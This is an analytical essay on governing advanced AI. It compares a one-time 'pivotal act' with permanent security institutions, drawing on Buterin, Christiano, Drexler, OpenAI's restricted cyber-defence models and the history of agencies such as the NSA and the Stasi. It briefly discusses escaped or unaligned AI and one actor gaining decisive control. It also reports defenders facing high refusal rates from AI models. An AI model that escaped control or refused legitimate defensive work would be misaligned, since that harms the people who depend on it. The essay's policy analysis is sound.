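Buterin is less confident about superintelligence. One way to apply his approach would be to have many people and companies develop many AI systems, so that none became far more powerful than the rest. He worries that this balance is inherently unstable. He writes that his worry comes partly from trying to maintain similar diversity in Ethereum, whose developers have tried to keep any single program or group from dominating the network.

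In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin went further and described a way to pause AI. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. In an emergency, withholding authorisation could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. He would turn to this only if legal liability for AI developers and users seemed too weak.

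This would be coercive, since owners couldn't run their own chips without permission. But the authorisation would cover either every chip or none. Any one of the three bodies could stop everybody's machines, but they couldn't switch off a rival's while keeping a friend's running. This power is therefore much harder to turn into ordinary political control than that of an inspectorate that grants licences case by case, although the bodies could still extract concessions by threatening to stop the world's chips.

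In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided and rejects the idea that safety requires any one decisive step. He argues that aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned systems are. They could also use up what he calls "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, securing vulnerable computers would leave an escaped AI with fewer places to go.

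Several small reductions in risk can add up to a large one, even if no single measure is decisive. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, and ten independent measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk. The yearly chance falls to about 0.2%, and the total chance over thirty years falls from about 45% to about 6%.

The calculation assumes that the measures fail independently. A sufficiently capable AI might get past all ten for the same reason, for example because none of their designers had imagined what it could do, and then ten measures would be worth little more than one. Yudkowsky expects something like this. A risk of 0.2% a year also adds up to a better than even chance of catastrophe within about 350 years. This matters less to Christiano, who is talking about getting through a limited period of danger, than to someone who thinks, as Bostrom does, that the danger may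 come from technology in general.

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* takes a similar position to Christiano's. It asserts, deliberately without caveats, that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection is more important than prevention. But someone has to respond to what is detected, and Christiano's demonstrations of risk would presumably work partly by persuading governments to regulate. Both approaches still need some coercion, but they leave more of it to existing governments and courts, which are already accountable, at least in democracies.

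### When one defender pulls ahead

If many organisations share the work of defence, none of them is a standing security apparatus for the whole world. The danger is that AI progress will be uneven and one of them will outgrow the others.

Drexler thinks the automation of AI research is compatible with many independent groups, which is roughly how the field works now. But he says that if progress accelerates steeply and the best tools are proprietary, wide gaps could open between competitors and leave one leader with the strongest capabilities. He also accepts that a large lead in tasks such as hacking, strategy or economic production could give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. An organisation that didn't need anyone else's consent would then control the AI services he describes.

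In a simple model, ten defenders start out equal and capability is a single number. If one defender's capability doubles every six months and each of the others' doubles every year, the leader will be stronger than the other nine combined after a little over three years. If all ten instead improve at the leader's pace, but the other nine are always a year behind, the leader is four times as strong as any one of them, and the nine together are still more than twice as strong as the leader. They keep their joint advantage as long as they stay less than about nineteen months behind.

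On these assumptions, the balance of power among defenders depends mostly on how quickly others can copy the leader. Sharing the best systems helps the other defenders keep up, but it also makes those systems easier for attackers to get. Restricting access to keep them from attackers lets the leader extend its lead.

Drexler notes that policymakers may want either centralisation or decentralisation. A central organisation is easier to control from above. Policymakers could instead split defence among several organisations, so that none could act alone and each could see what the others were doing. For example, one might operate the sensors, another might decide what counts as a threat, and a third might have the only means of stopping it. The arrangement would still be permanent and coercive, but anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to capture all three. It would also respond more slowly,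 which is a serious drawback if attacks take minutes.

Premise 3's claim of permanence is therefore better supported than its other claims. As long as people can build dangerous systems, somebody has to keep defending against them. Some coercion also seems unavoidable for threats that victims can't protect themselves against, but how much depends on how far passive defence can go, which nobody knows yet. The services don't require a single controlling body, but one becomes likely if the leader's advantage grows large enough, and the same advantage would let that leader carry out a pivotal act.

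### Who may use the strongest defensive models

Cyber security is an early example of these choices, because AI companies already have systems that can both find and exploit flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after tests showed critical hacking abilities. When the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

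OpenAI gives approved defenders greater access through a programme called Daybreak, which CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes as a way of supplying unreleased models to private organisations and governments for defence. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported that these come without the usual system-level cyber guardrails, while OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* says they have safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cyber security, which can confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

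The newest of these is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026) says access is restricted to authorised security researchers. The model went first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch. OpenAI says it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. Before the release, the model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. It also worked on 948 in the kernel of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The reports differ on whether it developed working exploits for all 948 or prepared patches for 948 potential problems. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 for each Linux issue.

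OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's owners, who patched them. The patches protect everyone who installs them, including people whom OpenAI would never approve for Daybreak. So the company can restrict access to the tool, but not to the benefit of a public patch. Until the owners fixed their software, however, a private company knew of hundreds of possible ways into machines worldwide. Outsiders had to rely on it to use that knowledge well, which it did.

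People still do part of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) explains that Daybreak's agents trace a flaw through the code and propose a fix, which engineers review and test before adding it to the program. European agencies report useful results from dividing the work this way. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which two EU bodies used models from OpenAI and others to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 potential problems and confirmed that 95% were genuine. Poland's cyber response team found six flaws in a make of router with OpenAI's help, and the manufacturer released fixes.

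The same announcement lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency, and national authorities in France, Germany, Poland and Ukraine among the bodies that use OpenAI's models. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who defend essential services. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. This is far from a monopoly on defence, but the participants get their access from one company, which decides who qualifies. For GPT-6 Cyber, it has added stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of risky requests.

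Axios found that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails. If they are right, restricting access weakens the many small defenders on whom Buterin and Christiano rely, and makes everyone depend more on the few who have full access. Opening access would also help some attackers, and neither side has published figures showing which effect is larger.

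Daybreak doesn't coerce anyone the way an army or a court does. It fits the screening row of the table, since OpenAI can refuse a customer but can't search a laboratory or seize its chips. A refusal does the customer little harm if competitors offer equally good models. But if one company's model is far ahead and the world's software can't be kept safe without it, that company decides who can be secure when it chooses its customers.

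### What the Super Intelligence Force can do

Governments have the power to search and seize, and the United States has begun to organise itself around advanced AI. On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its job is to coordinate federal policy, although its name suggests an armed or investigative body. It will consult companies, consumer groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* notes that the administration has not presented it as a conventional regulator.

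The Force has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) reports that it will also examine how agencies learn about AI-related breaches and how they could respond better under their existing authority. None of these tasks involves licensing a model, inspecting a data centre or ordering a company to stop. But the Force's leaders have considerable power in their other jobs. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, and another member chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate companies and take them to court.

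The Force's purpose also differs from that of Drexler's services, which would be impartial. Trump's announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), tasks the Force with ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton said that being first would help the country deal with the risks, particularly those from its adversaries. Other governments might well feel threatened by a defensive system built on the principle that America should be first.

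The Justice Department has created a separate task force that is closer to active enforcement. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum of 13 October, made public on 5 November, under which the task force is to organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI. The task force includes the FBI and is the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. Prosecutors already had these powers and still have to prove their cases in court, but a central group now sets priorities and can ask to hear about investigations before they open.

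For the companies themselves, the administration relies on a voluntary accord they signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on dates for carrying it out at a meeting on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each is to set up an internal team and hire its own external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law.

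## How permanent security bodies keep power and how they lose it

Premise 4 is that a permanent security institution is harder to remove than whatever power remains after a pivotal act. Nobody has run a global AI security institution, so the nearest evidence comes from armies, intelligence services, regulators and emergency powers. Some of these have outlived the reasons given for creating them, and others disappeared within a few years.

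### Why it is hard to argue for closing one

A security body usually holds much of the evidence that others need to judge whether it is still necessary. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Officials replied that the NSA's surveillance programmes had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots. Senators who pressed for details learned that the phone records had mattered in perhaps one or two. In January 2014 an independent board with access to secret files reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The officials may not have lied, since the figure of 54 covered several programmes, but nobody outside could have checked it without the leak and the board.

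A security body that prevents attacks is also hard to tell apart from one that had nothing to do. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody attempts one serious attack every year and a 50% chance that there is no danger at all. If the security body stops 99% of attempts, the chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 90% if the danger is real and 100% if it isn't. After such a decade, the critic's probability that the danger is real should fall only from 50% to about 47%.

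Failure often brings a security body more power. American intelligence agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and within seven weeks Congress had passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government new surveillance powers. This may have been reasonable, because an agency can fail for lack of authority. But if a quiet decade and a disaster both count as reasons to keep a security body, its supporters can always argue for keeping it.

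People also stop maintaining their own defences. Suppose a town's households can stop 60% of burglaries with locks, dogs and watchmen. A new police force raises this to 95%, but over twenty years the households neglect their own precautions until these would stop only 20%. Closing the force would then leave the town much worse off than before it existed, so even people who opposed it at first have a good reason to keep it. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week. European governments had relied on American satellites for decades and could not quickly fill the gap.

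Finally, the people who work for a security body and the companies that supply it have more reason to defend it than most taxpayers have to attack it. If a programme costs 150 million taxpayers a dollar each and pays a thousand firms $150,000 each, the firms will hire lobbyists and the taxpayers won't notice. In 2010 the Washington Post counted 1,931 private companies working on American counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence. An agency is also much safer if it was created by law rather than by executive order. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) observed that laws are hard to change for the same reason that they are hard to pass.

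### When the guard could overthrow its employer

A body that commands armed force might also refuse to close. Political scientists use the term "guardianship dilemma" for the problem that a force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. A government that keeps the force weak to avoid a coup risks being defeated by someone else. The simple version of the dilemma implies that a coup becomes more likely as outside threats grow, because larger threats call for larger forces.

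McMahon and Slantchev (2015) built a formal model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* and found a flaw in this reasoning. Soldiers who seize power also inherit the government's enemies. After officers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, they still faced the Tuareg rebellion.

In the model, a ruler appoints a general and gives him resources. The general's strength, x, is those resources multiplied by his competence. The ruler's own guards have strength 1, and an outside enemy has strength T. A coup succeeds with probability x/(x + 1), and the general defeats the enemy with probability x/(x + T). He values his present position at b and ruling the country at 1, and he loses c if he attempts a coup. The enemy attacks whether or not he attempts one, so staying loyal is worth b × x/(x + T) to him, and a coup is worth x/(x + 1) × x/(x + T) − c.

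The table takes b = 0.25 and c = 0.3 from McMahon and Slantchev's graphs and assumes a general of strength 4, whose coup would succeed 80% of the time.

| Outside threat | Chance of defeating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (T = 1) | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| Large (T = 4) | 50% | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

A general who is loyal when the enemy is strong would be disloyal with the same army if the enemy were weak. If the ruler and the general both know how strong the enemy is, the ruler can always avoid a coup by limiting the general's resources, though the army may then be too weak to win. Muammar Qaddafi deliberately limited Libya's army in this way, while Saddam Hussein could relax his controls during the war with Iran because his soldiers were fighting for the survival of the state.

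In the model, coups become possible again when the general can see the threat and the ruler has to guess. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small gives the general only enough resources to meet a small one. The general then stays loyal, but a large enemy may defeat them both. A ruler who is confident enough that the threat is large provides more. If the threat turns out to be small, the general has a strong army, little to fear from outside, and a reason to attempt a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from the two sides' different beliefs about the threat, and that responding to a serious threat is not dangerous in itself.

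A global AI security body would be an extreme case, because its purpose is to know more about dangerous AI than anyone else. On this model, the riskiest time would be after the danger had faded but before anyone outside the body knew, which is also when the body should be closing.

Extra strength makes the guard harder to keep loyal. A threat of about 3.3 is enough to keep the general loyal at strength 4, but at strength 20 it takes a threat of about 27. Drexler's generous margin of equipment makes sense against attackers, but it weakens the only thing that keeps the guard loyal in this model.

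Rulers can also choose guards who benefit from the existing order, which raises b. Under apartheid, South Africa allowed only white soldiers in combat roles. Such guards are less likely to turn on their rulers, but anyone who wants to change the order has to overcome armed people with a great deal to lose.

Statistical studies find fewer coups in countries at war or in crisis. That fits the model, although soldiers who are too busy to plot would produce the same pattern. A coup would leave power concentrated, but with the guards instead of the founders.

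### How long government agencies last

People often assume that public bodies last forever, even though most cannot stage a coup. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), by the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, followed 175 US federal agencies that existed in 1923. By 1973 only 27 of them, about 15%, no longer existed.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 426 federal agencies created since 1946, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, found that 16 of the 63 federal bodies set up during Franklin Roosevelt's first term still existed in 2007.

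The yearly removal rates for the last two groups are rough estimates, calculated by dividing the number of endings by the years the agencies existed. Kaufman's rate is the yearly rate that would produce a 15% loss over fifty years.

| Study | Agencies | Share that ended | Approximate yearly removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923, followed to 1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.9% |
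| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 75% | 2.5% |

An agency would last about three hundred years on average if its chance of ending each year were a constant 0.3%, and about twenty-six years if it were 3.9%. Part of the gap between the two rates comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman began with agencies that had already survived until 1923 and left out any that began after that and ended before 1973. He also looked only at agencies within the executive departments, which may last longer than independent ones. He admitted that his selection heavily favoured continuity.

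Kaufman and Lewis also disagreed about what counts as an agency's death, which Libgober (2020) considers the main difficulty in the debate. If the former staff carry on the same work under a new legal name, Kaufman tends to say the agency survived, while Lewis may say it died and a new one was created. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry out the remaining functions. The National Biological Service lost its independence, but most of its staff and duties moved to the US Geological Survey.

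Premise 4 depends on whether somebody still holds the coercive power, so Lewis's figures probably overstate how often that power ends. If a government closed a surveillance agency and gave its files, computers and legal authority to another department, the people under surveillance would notice little difference. But Lewis is right that reorganisation can matter too, because it changes who appoints the leaders and how much influence the president has over them.

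Politics explains much of the variation. In Lewis's data, an agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it began. The risk more than tripled if control of the White House and Congress had passed entirely from one party to the other. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which supports the Washington Monthly's view. Agencies designed to be temporary were more than three and a half times as likely to end as the rest.

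An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age. More than half the New Deal bodies lasted no longer than twelve years, but nearly a third reached fifty. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) suggest that politicians have to learn how an agency performs before they decide to end it, so the risk rises at first, peaks about five years after the agency starts, and then declines. They also find that closures are less likely under divided government and when deficits are high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money. If an AI security body followed this pattern, its critics would have their best chance of closing it in its first decade, when people would still clearly remember the danger that led to its creation.

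A founder who fears the next president can protect an agency from the start by placing it outside the existing departments, giving its leaders fixed terms, and limiting how many may come from one party. Boin and colleagues report that Lewis found a significantly lower risk of termination among agencies with these features, but their own results suggest that the effects of design change over an agency's life. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, worries about how such protection changes the mix of agencies over time. If a government started with a hundred insulated agencies that each had a 2% chance of ending every year, and a hundred ordinary ones with a 4% chance, only about 36 insulated and 13 ordinary agencies would remain after fifty years. About three-quarters of the survivors would be the kind that elected leaders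 find hardest to control.

These studies can't be used to estimate how often global security bodies would be abolished. Lewis left out agencies that the United States runs jointly with other countries, and Congress could abolish any agency he counted. No single legislature could abolish the agency in MIRI's draft treaty, because amendments need every member's consent.

### Emergencies that do not end

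An exit rule ends a power at a set time or on a set condition, so nobody has to fight to remove it. The US National Emergencies Act of 1976, for example, made every new emergency lapse after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933, and that about 470 provisions of law gave the president extra powers during an emergency.

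About fifty US national emergencies were in force in 2025. Jimmy Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, when he froze Iranian assets during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades.

The rule for ending a US national emergency is weak because the president, who holds the emergency powers, also decides whether to renew them. Congress could originally end an emergency by a simple majority of both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court decision undermined that procedure, so Congress changed the law, and it now needs either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency Donald Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, but with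 Joe Biden's signature.

The number of emergencies makes the problem look larger than it is. Most of them let the government sanction particular foreign people and organisations, and legislators would readily pass many of them as ordinary laws. The emergencies are better evidence that a yearly deadline achieves little than that a president has fifty separate dictatorial powers.

Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) offers a general theory of why such powers accumulate. Government expands during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs called this a ratchet. It is partly institutional, because agencies and legal precedents remain available for the next crisis, and partly ideological, because people grow used to things they would once have resisted. US federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5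 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion in the 1920s.

Spending is a poor measure of power, though. Prices had risen, and much of the money in the 1920s went to interest on the war debt and payments to veterans. Higgs cared more about the scope of the government's authority than about its budget, but authority is much harder to measure.

Critics have also pointed to large reversals. Aaron Friedberg argued in 2000 that Americans' distrust of central power kept the United States from becoming a garrison state even during the Cold War. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected in 2003 that believers in a civil liberties ratchet had not explained why liberties should only shrink. If every emergency permanently reduced liberty, they argued, Americans would have very little left, yet in many respects their liberties had grown. The American armed forces illustrate both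 sides. They shrank from about twelve million people in 1945 to about one and a half million in 1947, then grew again for the Korean War and stayed at roughly two million or more until the end of the Cold War. A ratchet could explain why they stayed that large, but so could the continued existence of the Soviet Union.

### Two surveillance powers with expiry dates

Congress has put a stronger exit rule on some surveillance powers. They expire unless Congress votes to renew them, so the agencies that use them cannot extend their own authority.

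Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the FBI obtain court orders for business records and other "tangible things" in terrorism and espionage investigations. It was also the legal basis for the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. In 2015, after the Snowden leak, Congress ended bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower programme in which the phone companies kept the records. The NSA shut this programme down in early 2019 after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to have. A government study found that the programme cost $100 million over four years and produced one significant investigation. Section 215 expired on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, Trump threatened a veto, and the bill never became law.

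The law then returned to a much narrower version from before 2001, which covered records from businesses such as hotels and car hire firms. But the FBI could keep using the expired powers in any investigation that had begun before the deadline, and some investigations last for many years.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a much more valuable power to the agencies. It lets them collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 to give parts of an earlier, secret programme a legal basis. Officials credit it with helping to stop terrorist attacks and to find the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri, whom the US killed in a drone strike in 2022, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. In April 2024 Congress renewed it for two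 years. An amendment to require a warrant for searching Americans' messages failed in the House by a vote of 212 to 212.

For the next renewal, in April 2026, House leaders tried for a five-year extension and then for the eighteen-month one that Trump wanted, but about twenty Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the shorter one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). Congress settled for a ten-day extension. The House later passed a three-year renewal, but seven Republican senators joined the Democrats in opposing it in June, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and Section 702 lapsed the next day.

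Collection continued after the law lapsed because it rests on certifications that a special court approves once a year, and the law allows collection until they expire. The court had approved the latest ones on 17 March, which gave the agencies another nine months after the lapse. Phone and internet companies still have to hand over data, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports his warning that companies might begin to refuse if Congress did not act soon.

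The House vote in June was only partly about surveillance. Democrats had refused to extend the law while Bill Pulte, a Trump loyalist with no known national security experience, was acting director of national intelligence. Trump later tied renewal to his own bill on elections. An expiry date gives legislators something to bargain with, which they can use for purposes unrelated to the expiring power.

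Meanwhile, the government controlled some of the evidence Congress needed. International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the court's March opinion objected to search filters that let analysts access Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law had required since 2024. The government had until 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary. By late October it had published neither, and two Democratic senators accused it of hiding serious abuses to win renewal.

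A week after the ruling, an official fact sheet credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance in its searches for Americans' data. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary hostile to the programme, searches made through the filters did not appear in the logs, so auditors could not have counted them. Suppose analysts log 1,000 searches and 11 of them break the rules, for a compliance rate of 98.9%. If the analysts also make 200 improper searches without logging them, the true rate is about 82%, but an audit of the log alone would still show 98.9%.

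Supporters of renewal tried to pass it before the new Congress met in January. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were among them, and that privacy advocates accused the two of spurning voters. Warner said renewal would have to be part of a larger bill. Reform groups objected that if this was the annual defence bill, legislators would have to accept warrantless searches or vote against the whole defence budget. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. Unless Congress acts, collection has to stop on 17 March 2027.

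Section 215 seems to have lapsed mainly because few people could show it was useful, and its largest user had already given up on it. Section 702 has powerful defenders, and they may well get it back. Even so, each deadline has forced them to offer concessions in return for votes. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches, and the House's 2026 version added monthly reviews and criminal penalties for deliberate violations. Himes warned officials to renew before January because the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

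### What outsiders can take hold of

All this happened because Section 702 is a public law with an expiry date, a supervising court and officials whom Congress can question. A standing body also needs money every year, so a legislature can close it by refusing to fund it. In 1995 the new Republican majority in Congress ended funding for the US Bureau of Mines, which had existed for some eighty-five years. Within three months the bureau had closed and more than 1,200 employees had lost their jobs. Lawmakers can also narrow a standing body's legal mandate and dismiss its leaders.

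Colombia's main civilian intelligence service, the DAS, also ended this way. It had illegally spied on judges, journalists and opposition politicians. Prosecutors and reporters uncovered the spying, courts convicted former directors, and President Juan Manuel Santos dissolved the service in 2011. Most of its staff moved to other government bodies, and a smaller agency took over its intelligence work. The dissolution counts as a death by Lewis's definition and perhaps not by Kaufman's, but the people who had run the illegal operations lost their power.

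Outsiders might have none of these ways to remove a small group that kept its capabilities after a pivotal act. The group could have no public budget or legal mandate, and outsiders might not know who belonged to it, so they could not cut off its funding or summon its director to a hearing. In this respect, a permanent institution can be easier to remove than a group that was meant to be temporary but never fully disbanded.

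But public means of controlling an institution work only if somebody outside it is strong enough to use them. Congress could close the Bureau of Mines because the Bureau had no armed force and no secret files on members of Congress. A better test is a body that had both armed force and secret files, in a country without free elections.

### How the Stasi ended

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, was about as entrenched as a security body can be. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million. It had its own armed units and prisons, and no court or parliament could restrain it. It called itself the shield and sword of the ruling party. Few people that summer would have thought it likely to be removed within a year, but by the following spring it no longer existed.

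The Stasi failed despite being well informed about the opposition. In June 1989 it reported on about 160 opposition groups and put their membership at around 2,500 people, a reasonable estimate. But it couldn't tell the leadership how to satisfy the much larger number of people who were fed up and belonged to no group.

Events outside East Germany came first. Mikhail Gorbachev had made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue its government, though more than 300,000 of them were stationed in the country. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West. Those who stayed could watch them leave on West German television.

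On 9 October some 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. Thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen were waiting, and many of the marchers expected a massacre like the one in Beijing that June. The local commanders had no clear orders from Berlin and decided not to attack, which was enough to bring down the leaders they were supposed to protect. The guardianship model leaves out this possibility because it covers only forces that stay loyal or stage a coup.

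Erich Honecker, the party leader, lost power nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November. The government then tried to save the Stasi by renaming it the Office for National Security. In early December smoke rose from Stasi buildings, and people realised that officers were destroying files. Citizens in Erfurt occupied the local headquarters on 4 December, and others across the country soon did the same. The officers were armed but let them in. The government planned to replace the office with two smaller services, but had to give up in January after further protests. On 15 January 1990 a crowd stormed the headquarters in Berlin. East Germany held free elections in March and joined West Germany in October.

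Stasi officers had several reasons not to fight. Their party was divided and had stopped giving them sensible orders. Their state was deeply in debt to Western lenders. West Germany, which was larger and richer, was ready to take over the police, the courts and the rest of government, so closing the Stasi would not leave the country defenceless. Officers could hope to live as private citizens afterwards, and very few went to prison.

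Even the Stasi's dissolution was incomplete. Its foreign intelligence branch got permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its files in the process.

The Soviet government broke up the KGB into several services after the agency's chairman helped lead the failed coup of August 1991. But the Russian state survived and its government still wanted a security service, so the new services kept much of the KGB's staff, buildings and methods. Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer who had run its main domestic successor, became acting president of Russia at the end of 1999. The Stasi disappeared more completely, largely because the East German state disappeared too.

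In Leipzig, officers chose not to shoot at their neighbours. If AI systems did the officers' work, that choice might never arise. The other causes of the Stasi's fall lay abroad. The Soviet Union withdrew its support, a border opened, and people could see that West Germany was doing better. A worldwide security body would have no foreign patron and no border for people to cross. Armies and intelligence services have always relied on people who could refuse to cooperate and have always faced rivals outside their reach, so we can't use their history to estimate how often a body without either constraint would be removed.

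## When each arrangement leaves more lasting power

Even without historical removal rates, we can compare how much lasting power each arrangement would leave if the threat, the number of dangerous years and the AI's capability were the same for both. The four-premise argument does not hold these conditions equal, because it compares an act that ends the danger at once with an institution that faces danger forever.

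### The same danger under two names

Under either arrangement, someone has to keep enforcing until conditions change for good. Suppose anyone with ten thousand advanced chips could build a catastrophic AI, and this remains true for thirty years, until researchers solve the alignment problem. For all thirty years, a group that burned the world's chips would have to stop people from replacing them, and an institution that licenses chips would have to keep inspecting. If researchers instead found a cheap alignment method in the second year and everybody adopted it, neither would have anything left to do.

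Power-years give a rough measure of lasting power. A group with full power over everyone else for one year holds one power-year, and so does a group with half as much power for two years. If controlling the world's large chip clusters amounts to 0.4 of full power, thirty years of that control comes to 12 power-years, whether a laboratory or an institution holds it. A month of overwhelming force at the start of the pivotal act adds less than 0.1 power-years.

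The totals differ if one enforcer holds more power than the job needs or keeps it afterward. A laboratory that used a general AI system to burn chips could use it for almost anything else, so it might hold nearly full power throughout, for a total of about 30 power-years. An institution with only inspectors and a register of chips would hold much less. But Drexler's defenders would have superintelligent services and equipment to spare, which could make them about as powerful as the laboratory.

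### How likely the group must be to keep its power

The case for the act is strongest when it needs no upkeep. Let q be the chance that the group keeps its power even then. Suppose a group that keeps its power holds full power for 100 years on average, and one that gives it up takes two years to do so. The act then leaves an average of 100q + 2(1 − q) power-years. A standing body with 40% of full power for an average of 50 years leaves 20 power-years, so the act leaves more if q is above about 18%.

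All these inputs are invented, and the break-even point moves a long way when they change.

| Assumptions | Power-years if the group keeps power | If it steps down | Standing body | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 2 | 20 | 18% |
| AI makes the body last 200 years | 100 | 2 | 80 | 80% |
| AI makes both last four times as long | 400 | 2 | 80 | 20% |
| The body needs only 0.1 of full power | 100 | 2 | 5 | 3% |
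| The group must first enforce at full power for 30 years | 130 | 32 | 20 | None: the act always leaves more |

The 80% figure is the best result for the act, but it holds only if AI helps the institution and not the act. If AI helps both equally, the break-even point falls back to about 20%.

Nobody knows what q would be. Of the coups between 1991 and 2004, 26% led to no competitive election within five years. A q of 26% would be above the break-even point in the starting case and far below 80%. Without foreign donors to press the group, q might well be higher.

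Power-years are also only a rough guide to entrenchment, since a long-lived body may be easy to remove. And an average is a poor measure of the small chance of permanent lock-in. A 1% chance that the standing body lasts a million years would add 4,000 power-years to its average and outweigh everything else in the table.

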